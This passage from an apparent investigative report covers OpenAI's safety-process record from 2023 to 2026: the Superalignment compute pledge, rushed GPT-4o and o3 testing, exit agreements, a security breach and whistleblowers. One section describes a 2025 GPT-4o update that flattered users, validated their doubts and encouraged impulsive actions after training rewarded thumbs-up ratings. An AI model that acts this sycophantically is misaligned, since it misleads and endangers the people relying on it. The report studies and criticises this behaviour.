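### The resignations

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike explained his reasons publicly on 17 May (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months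 and had sometimes struggled for compute.

Leike's statement counts for more than the anonymous accounts because he was in the best position to know and used his own name. But it is narrower than theirs, since he did not mention the 20% pledge or say how much compute his team had received. His remark that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" could describe a team that had a generous budget and wanted more, although that is hard to reconcile with what his colleagues said.

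OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of its Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, would apparently lead the alignment work, according to the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. Rosie Campbell's 2026 testimony seems to date the team's end later. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and Superalignment. The May 2024 reports are more likely to have the date right, since journalists wrote them at the time.

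Leike soon joined Anthropic, saying he wanted to "continue the superalignment mission" there (Fortune, 2024). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August. This is only a critic's estimate, but losses on that scale would have made it difficult to use a large research budget even if OpenAI had offered one.

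The shortage became public about ten months after the pledge, sooner than the India test, which took a year and a half to come out. The shortage probably would have taken longer to become public if the two leaders had stayed.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions about the compute. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed "to keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". As Kahn describes it, they favoured testing models already in development over theoretical work on future ones. That view is respectable, but it is close to the opposite of the reasoning behind the Superalignment team, and their reply did not explain what had happened to the 20%. Later that month, OpenAI announced a board committee on safety, which Altman would help lead. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety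 board after angering employees*, treated the committee as a replacement for the disbanded team, though a board committee does not run research experiments.

In a letter of 22 July 2024, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge. They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage of its compute went to safety research if not. The senators described the pledge as a commitment of 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources", also omitting the words "secured to date".

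Altman replied publicly on 1 August in a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and that it had said so the previous July. According to NDTV's summary of his letter to the senators, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI would uphold the promise "over multiple years". Unlike Altman, Kwon kept the pledge's limit to compute already secured. Neither gave the percentage that the senators had asked for.

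Altman's version differs from what OpenAI said the previous July. The 2023 pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and the announcement described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If all safety work counts, the 20% can include filters, misuse detection and pre-release testing, much of which OpenAI would have paid for anyway.

### Two defences

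OpenAI can reasonably argue that the compute was never meant for one team. It said from the beginning that it expected many teams to contribute, so headlines claiming it had promised the whole 20% to the Superalignment team went further than the fuller version of the pledge. But this defence works only if other teams were using a good deal of compute on superintelligence alignment. OpenAI could have shown that with a single figure, the obvious reply to Fortune.

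The other defence is that OpenAI planned to supply most of the compute later. The pledge covered four years from July 2023, so technically the deadline of July 2027 has not passed. There was also a good reason to wait, because the team wanted to build an automated researcher first and then scale it up, which would take far more compute than the early experiments.

But OpenAI also wanted to solve the problem within those four years, and providing most of the compute in the final year would leave little time to use the results. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which models the economics of a lab dividing its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, supports using more of the safety compute early. In its baseline case, the lab should take compute from customers for safety research disproportionately near the start, because the resulting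 knowledge lowers risk later. This policy reduces the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and because they compare the policy with development at full speed, they do not measure how much worse a late start would be.

The reported conduct of OpenAI's executives is also hard to reconcile with a plan to provide most of the compute later. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati about the missing compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If there had been such a plan, she would presumably have mentioned it. OpenAI also disbanded the team in the first year, which would be a strange decision if it expected to greatly expand the team's work.

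On the evidence so far, OpenAI under-resourced the Superalignment team by any ordinary understanding of what it had announced, which makes this a safety-process lapse. OpenAI may not have broken the literal promise, which may even be easy to keep by now, since in the illustration the entire 0.2C is only 2.5% of the company's compute in the fourth year. But the researchers lost the chance to use that compute in 2023 and 2024.

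### What would have made the pledge checkable

OpenAI first needed to state the total computing power from which the 20% would be calculated. It could have published that total in GPU-hours, or shared it in confidence with an auditor if it was commercially sensitive. It also had to say whether the total included chips on order and how it would compare old chips with new ones.

A schedule would have told the team how much compute to expect each quarter. Schedules can also be tied to model capability instead of dates. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that developers commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach a given score on a capability index, with larger shares to follow. The 25% deserves little weight because it comes from a loose comparison with safety spending at nuclear plants. The trigger is the useful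 part, because outsiders could tell when the compute was due.

The third requirement is a log of who used which chips, for how long and for what purpose. OpenAI must have had something similar already, since it set compute budgets every quarter and handled requests in between. The log also has to classify each piece of work, which is harder than counting hours because some work has more than one purpose. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would count any such mixed work as capabilities research. This rule excludes some genuine safety projects, but it stops a company from relabelling product development as safety research to meet a target.

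Finally, someone outside the team and the executive chain has to read the log. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and that a third-party auditor verify it. The developer would also describe a random sample of the projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development, which gives companies more reason to cheat than a research pledge does. They concede that determined cheating could defeat the basic version, and estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. A much cruder check would have been enough to tell 2% from 20% for OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

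### What developers disclosed later

OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the pledged compute it has delivered. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) gives a 20% figure, but for monitoring rather than the pledge. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the automated systems that monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, and it estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models.

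The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. If the share were, hypothetically, a tenth, monitoring would use compute equal to 2% of the total. That compute would also go toward using powerful models safely, which is different from research into controlling future ones. OpenAI wrote only that it was continuing "to invest aggressively" in alignment research.

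Anthropic has been more specific, publishing a set of measures of its development work, including how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

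Anthropic's figure has a denominator and a date, which makes it better than anything OpenAI has released about its pledge. The denominator covers only research and development, so the share of all Anthropic's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, must be smaller. A single week may also not be typical, since one large training run could shift the balance. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that the percentage does not measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. That is a fair point and applies to OpenAI as well, but OpenAI chose to make its promise in compute.

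Outsiders cannot yet check the 6% figure, which Anthropic calculated using its own definition of safety. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams so that they can monitor such figures. The public might not see all of the evidence, however. An early example of outside access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, an independent evaluation group, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

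Secrecy is less of an obstacle to verifying a compute share, because Anthropic has already published the number. If Anthropic let an evaluator read the underlying log, the evaluator could say whether the number was right without revealing any projects.

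## The one-week safety test of GPT-4o and later reports of shortened testing, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Leike resigned. It was the first major model to go through the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing models for severe risks, which it had published five months earlier. Staff had one week to run the tests. Some of them later said the process had failed, while the company said it had cut no corners. The two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about the value of a rushed test.

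### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Under the framework, staff test a model in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself and gather resources without help.

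Staff rate the risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical on a scorecard, once before adding safety measures and once after. For the first rating, they are supposed to include versions of the model specially trained for misuse, because a determined attacker might build one. OpenAI may release a model only if it rates medium or below in every category with safety measures in place.

The Preparedness team runs the tests and reports the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company. The group weighs the evidence, and its chair sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates). The board can reverse leadership's decision and must receive the documents without having to ask for them. This is an improvement on 2022, when Toner had to request the GPT-4 approvals herself.

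However, the advisory group has limited power. Leadership appoints its members and can make decisions without it, since the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) found that OpenAI kept this arrangement when it revised the framework in April 2025, and that the chief executive could still bypass the group and its recommendations.

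The framework also sets no minimum time for testing or for the group's review. OpenAI did foresee that commercial pressure might be a problem. It planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how well the process would withstand "the pressures of our business". It also created a fast track for urgent reviews, but only for rare cases where a severe risk develops quickly.

### The week before the launch

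The Washington Post reported on the GPT-4o tests in July 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. The criticism came from three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. Most of the chronology came from an anonymous member of OpenAI's Preparedness team, who gave the company's side.

By this person's account, he realised in April that testing time would be tight. He spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, and they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

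A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so that it could start testing as soon as the final model was ready. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party celebrating GPT-4o. The team then completed the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from staff, and the model launched on the date OpenAI's leaders had set.

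One of the three critics told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that the company had treated its new safety rules as an afterthought. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The Preparedness team member said a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

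### Skipping, rushing and changing the outcome

People who cite this episode often conflate three claims: that OpenAI skipped the tests, that it rushed them, and that no result could have changed the launch.

Little evidence supports the claim that OpenAI skipped the tests. The Post does not report any of its sources saying so, and the critics who complained about having only a week assumed that the tests took place. The rehearsals and the money spent on evaluators also suggest that the Preparedness team took the work seriously.

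The claim that OpenAI rushed the tests is among the best established in these cases, because the company's own representative admitted it. He said the team told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again". Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future, which suggests that the tests had too little.

It is harder to say whether this was a lapse, but on balance it looks like one, though milder than Microsoft's unapproved test in India. The framework set no minimum testing time, so OpenAI did not violate its wording by finishing in a week. But OpenAI had promised a rigorous process, and it fitted that process to a launch date. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is the most worrying part of the account. A well-prepared team can run many tests in a few days, but the group had to judge whether the results were convincing, which is difficult to rehearse before the results exist.

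It is less clear whether a bad result could have changed the launch. The party invitations are weak evidence, since a company can cancel a party. The fallback plan is more informative, and suggests that leaders were prepared to release a different model after a bad result but meant to release something on 13 May whatever the tests found.

That plan may have been sensible if staff had tested the earlier version properly, but it depended on someone recognising an alarming result within days and persuading leaders to switch models just before a major launch. GPT-4o passed, so nobody found out whether the plan would have worked.

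Held said that OpenAI had initially kept back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue its safety work, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that the voice function had slipped to the autumn because of continuing safety tests. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed an entire model, Astra, out of concern that hackers could use it to outpace defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These delays show that OpenAI could postpone a release for safety reasons, but the 2026 decision is weak evidence of what it would have done in May 2024.

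### What the system card left out

OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch and the month after the Post's article. The table compares some of the results with the "high" rating that would have blocked the release.

| Category | What a "high" rating means | Selected results for GPT-4o | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Can find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help | Solved 19% of hacking challenges at high-school level, 0% at college level and 1% at professional level, with ten attempts at each | Low |
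| Biological threats | Can help someone with basic training create a known threat, or an expert create a new one | Scored 69% on a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | Low |
| Persuasion | Can sway opinion as effectively as a person who changes a whole country | Text was more persuasive than professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall | Medium |
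| Autonomy | Can do open-ended AI research that would be a significant step towards improving itself | Completed none of 100 attempts at copying itself and gathering resources from start to finish | Low |

These results make the staff's confidence look reasonable. GPT-4o barely reached a medium rating for persuasion and was far from high in any category. By OpenAI's account, it also roughly matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, so nobody had much reason to expect a large increase in dangerous abilities.

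The card does not mention the one-week limit, the complaints from some staff or the fallback plan. It describes evaluations "throughout model training and development, including a final sweep before model launch", but does not say how long that sweep lasted. It was presumably the week the Post described. If so, the card's description is accurate, and it gives OpenAI a better defence than the company gave the Post, because testing was not limited to the final week.

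However, the card also includes work that OpenAI had not finished by the launch. More than 100 outside red teamers worked on the model from early March until late June, about six weeks after its public release. METR and Apollo Research tested the model after OpenAI released the text version. A study of how persuasive the voice version was surveyed participants again a week later, so it could hardly have fit into a one-week test.

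Much of this later work concerned voice, which OpenAI had not yet released, so it was reasonable to continue it after May. The card says the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results, but it does not date the main evaluations or the group's recommendation, so readers can't tell how much evidence the group had on 13 May or how long it had to consider it. OpenAI could have solved this by dating each test.

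Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that the public has "no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed". The GPT-4o card supports his point, since it gave readers who hadn't seen the Post's article no reason to suspect that the tests were rushed.

The disclosure lag, the time between a lapse and the first public account describing it as one, was about two months. This was much shorter than the lag for the India test, but the model was in wide use by then.

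### Reports that testing had fallen to days

A news report the following spring raised doubts about OpenAI's promise to allow more time. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April, reported that testers feared the company was rushing out its technology without enough safeguards. The newspaper spoke to eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). They said they had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months.

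They were most worried about o3, which OpenAI was preparing to release, perhaps as soon as the following week. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes someone involved in testing o3, who said that OpenAI "had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important" and called the hurry reckless. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, a current tester similarly said that the company should be getting more cautious, not less.

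Comparing GPT-4's six months with o3's few days overstates how much safety testing was shortened. GPT-4's six months included research and changes to the model as well as tests, and an outside tester with a few days' access to o3 sees only part of the safety work. A large reduction is still very likely, because eight people made the same complaint.

OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient by automating parts of it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports.

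Automation can justify a shorter schedule for some tests. A computer can give a model thousands of hacking problems overnight and mark the answers. But automation helps less with a study in which biologists attempt a task with and without the model, and it does little to reveal a danger that nobody has thought to test for. According to Windows Central, someone familiar with GPT-4's testing said that dangerous capabilities were found two months into the process. If that is right, a test lasting a few days would have missed them unless staff already knew what to look for.

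The Financial Times also reported two narrower criticisms that are easier to check. One was that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, staff specially train a model to see whether it could help with something like a biological weapon. The Decoder notes that the safety report for a newer model, o3-mini, mentioned such a result for GPT-4o but gave none for newer models. OpenAI said that there was no agreed requirement for this kind of training and that it was open about its methods.

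In its 2023 framework, OpenAI committed to evaluating versions of a model trained for the particular kind of misuse, even if no industry standard required this. If the newspaper was right that OpenAI did not run such tests on its newer models, that is stronger evidence of a lapse than the number of days spent testing, because OpenAI had made no commitment in the framework about how long testing would last.

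The other criticism was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that staff change further before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. In its system card for o3-mini, OpenAI had disclosed that it evaluated a "near-final checkpoint", among other versions, and warned that the released model's exact scores might differ. Still, if automation has made the tests as quick as the company says, rerunning them on the final version should take little time.

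### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

Three days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card.

The same week, in a post about its revised framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". Releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card did not break this promise if GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI could fairly argue that it was not, because the company already offered models that were more capable in many respects, such as GPT-4.5 and o1. But the post also listed o3-mini among the releases for which OpenAI had published findings, and o3-mini was a small, relatively cheap model that came out after o1. It is not obvious why o3-mini needed a published assessment and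 GPT-4.1 did not.

The missing system card matters because OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models, and so which ones it owes the public a report on. A company under pressure to release models quickly has a reason to interpret that term narrowly. The card's absence is little evidence of whether OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 properly. In 2026 there was another dispute about whether OpenAI had followed its framework, this time over other models.

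### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Later in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This time the company itself published a detailed account of what its review had missed.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

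OpenAI thinks the cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like being agreed with, so this reward may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the update did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But some of the expert testers, who judged the model's behaviour by talking to it, said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems. The company trusted the good scores over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

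OpenAI published this account, its second, on 2 May, a week after the rollout. The software developer Simon Willison had called the first explanation "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) compared the second to a good postmortem, the kind of report engineers write after a system fails. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* was more critical. It compared the account with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and concluded that the company had released the update prematurely.

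In its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI described the warning it had received, the decision it had made and why that decision was wrong. It was much less frank in the GPT-4o system card about the week of testing in May 2024. Part of the reason must be that users could see the sycophancy but not the hurried tests. OpenAI had to withdraw the update, and it could hardly do that without an explanation.

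OpenAI probably also found it easier to be frank about the update because it does not seem to have skipped or shortened any step its rules required. Staff ran the usual tests, which were not good enough, and leaders misjudged the results. That makes the update a failure of judgment and test design more than a safety-process lapse. OpenAI's account leaves out who made the decision and whether the Safety Advisory Group took part.

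OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers. Both changes would help with similar problems in future if the testers have enough time with the model to notice them.

### The lawsuits

The one-week test also figures in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). PPC Land reports their claim that Altman moved the launch to the day before a Google event, compressing months of planned evaluation into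 seven days. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, according to Tech Policy Press.

More families and users have since sued OpenAI. A group of suits in November 2025 alleged that the company rushed GPT-4o to market without adequate safeguards (Fortune, 2025), and others followed in June 2026.

The complaints about the week in May 2024 often repeat the same source, so a growing number of them is not necessarily growing evidence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both quote an employee as saying that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. That employee is the anonymous source the Post quoted in July 2024.

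Some of the allegations go further than the Post, which reported that OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and that employees complained, but not that Altman overruled anyone or that the company had planned months of tests. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, makes its claims about OpenAI's conduct "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things a party believes but does not know first-hand. The lawyers may have good grounds, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, but until such documents emerge these claims remain allegations.

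The Raines' lawyers expect to show that the safety team objected to the release and that Sutskever left over it, according to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025). The objections are plausible given the Post's report, but the claim about Sutskever looks doubtful. He had been absent from OpenAI since the failed attempt to remove Altman six months earlier, which seems a more likely reason for his departure.

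Also, the one-week test that the Post described was for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, not the kind of harm in these cases. OpenAI could have run those tests for another month and still learned little about how GPT-4o treated a distressed teenager. The allegation about red teaming is more relevant, because self-harm was one of the subjects that OpenAI's outside red teamers covered.

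The amended complaint also makes a stronger argument, that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single questions, although people used it for long conversations. The lawyers infer this from a later system card. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Longer testing with single questions might not have revealed this problem.

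OpenAI had seen hints of a related problem before it published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024. The card describes early testers who talked to the model as though they had formed a bond with it, including one who said, "This is our last day together". OpenAI wrote that these cases appeared benign but needed further study. According to its system card addendum for GPT-5.1, OpenAI later expanded its standard pre-release safety checks to test for emotional reliance and to cover conversations with users who may be experiencing delusions or mania.

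## Exit agreements, an undisclosed security breach and staff who spoke out, 2023 to 2024

Many of the people who described safety lapses at OpenAI in 2024 would not give their names, partly because of the exit agreements OpenAI gave departing staff. Until May of that year, the company asked them to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose their shares if they refused. They also had to keep the promise secret, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees stayed quiet because they had no complaints or because they had agreed to.

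### The exit papers

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. Staff tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already earned. On 17 May, Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI had made this equity conditional on an exit agreement. A non-disparagement clause barred departing staff from ever criticising OpenAI, and a non-disclosure clause barred them from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

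Five days later, a second Vox article used hundreds of pages of leaked documents to show how OpenAI got people to sign. Former employees had 60 days to sign a general release, giving up legal claims against the company, or lose their equity. But in two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, an OpenAI representative refused. Another person asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

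One former employee consulted a lawyer and declined to sign the first version. OpenAI then made a different threat, to exclude him from future tender offers. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock market, so someone excluded from these sales could own valuable shares and be unable to sell them. OpenAI could then still truthfully say that it had never taken away anyone's equity.

Non-disparagement clauses are common, and some of this was ordinary corporate practice. In *OpenAI Fallout*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes speaking to a person who drafts such agreements for a living. This person at first defended OpenAI's terms as mostly standard, but objected to the seven-day deadline and to calling a document a "release of claims" when it also banned criticism for life. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity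 was "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later disclosed the test of GPT-4 in India, left OpenAI without signing the exit agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and he said that refusing meant giving up what would probably have become a huge sum of money. OpenAI soon promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, so he may have kept his, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. Mowshowitz writes that everyone who left before Kokotajlo had signed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, so if Mowshowitz is right, the threat to cancel equity worked for years.

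### What the executives knew

Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

The leaked documents make this hard to believe. On 10 April 2023, Altman signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Under them, former employees who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose their vested equity. The company could also reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed, and decide who took part in tender offers. Kwon signed a letter setting out the 60-day rule, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disclosure agreement.

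Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the clauses, because chief executives can sign long documents without reading every clause. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into papers he signed. Kwon wrote in May that "the team" had caught the problem about a month earlier, while Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI dated the discovery to February. Lightcap's signature is on exit papers with similar terms from as late as 29 April, so whatever executives knew in 2023, OpenAI kept using the terms after people at the company had noticed the problem.

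In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI staff asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had misled employees about his knowledge of the exit terms. The judge refused the brief because it made factual assertions and would not help the court with the legal questions then before it, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*. The refusal is therefore not evidence for or against Markov's claim.

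### OpenAI's retreat

Altman at first invited former employees who were worried about their agreements to contact him individually, according to the forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. This offer was ill-suited to people who were afraid to criticise his company. Within days, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. It wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers.

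These changes removed the most direct threat but left two gaps. Mowshowitz suggests that some key people had probably negotiated mutual agreements, and these people would often have had the most to tell. OpenAI also did not promise to let its critics sell their shares. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but this did not cover people who refuse to sign or who speak out. When senators pressed OpenAI on tender offers that summer, it repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity.

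The exit agreements made safety-process lapses harder to discover, though they were not lapses themselves. Kokotajlo made his allegation about the India test on 4 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI backed down on the agreements. He had not signed his, but many former colleagues who could have supported his account presumably had signed theirs.

### The intruder in the internal forum

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting that April and also told the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI.

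The New York Times reported the breach on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with the matter (Fox Business, *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*). They said executives kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. According to these sources, the executives did not contact law enforcement because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government and so posed no threat to national security.

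The first reason is common, since companies usually announce a breach to warn the people whose data they have lost. The second is weaker, because the FBI is better placed than an AI company to work out whom a hacker works for, and OpenAI has not published the evidence for its belief.

The break-in was an incident, but OpenAI's silence afterwards is harder to call a lapse, since no known rule or promise at the time required the company to report a theft of this kind. Its directors were also better informed about the breach than they had been about the India test. Still, the public learned of the breach only about fifteen months after the staff meeting, although anyone who attended could have told a journalist.

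### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

At least one employee thought the response to the breach was inadequate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. Fortune (2024) presents the memo as a response to the forum breach. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024.

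Aschenbrenner gave his account on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June. He said that human resources had formally warned him after he raised his concerns with the board, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He learned that OpenAI's leaders were unhappy he had shared the memo, apparently because the directors had then "hassled" them about security. He said OpenAI told him when it dismissed him that the memo was a major reason. He also said a lawyer had questioned him about his views on AI progress and his team's loyalty to the company.

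OpenAI said it had dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the news in The Information, reported that OpenAI had also dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had given three outside researchers a brainstorming document for feedback. "That's the leak," NDTV quotes him as saying. He said the document was about the safety and security measures that future AI would require, and denied that it was sensitive. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

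Both sides may be partly right. Aschenbrenner sent a document outside the company, and most technology companies would treat that as serious if it contained secrets. But an employer that already wants someone gone may punish a breach it would forgive in others. Company politics may also have played a part. Woo and Palazzolo describe him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, notes that he had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign. Mowshowitz also cautions that the detailed account comes only from Aschenbrenner.

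The written warning would be the best evidence, because Aschenbrenner says he received it for going to the board, but neither side appears to have published it. If OpenAI criticised him in it for sending the memo, the company punished an employee for telling its directors about a security problem, whatever the reason for his later dismissal.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, the day the podcast came out, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind researcher, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. The prominent AI computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former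 OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Employees could fill the gap, but their confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

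1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or similar benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would allow staff to raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
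4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

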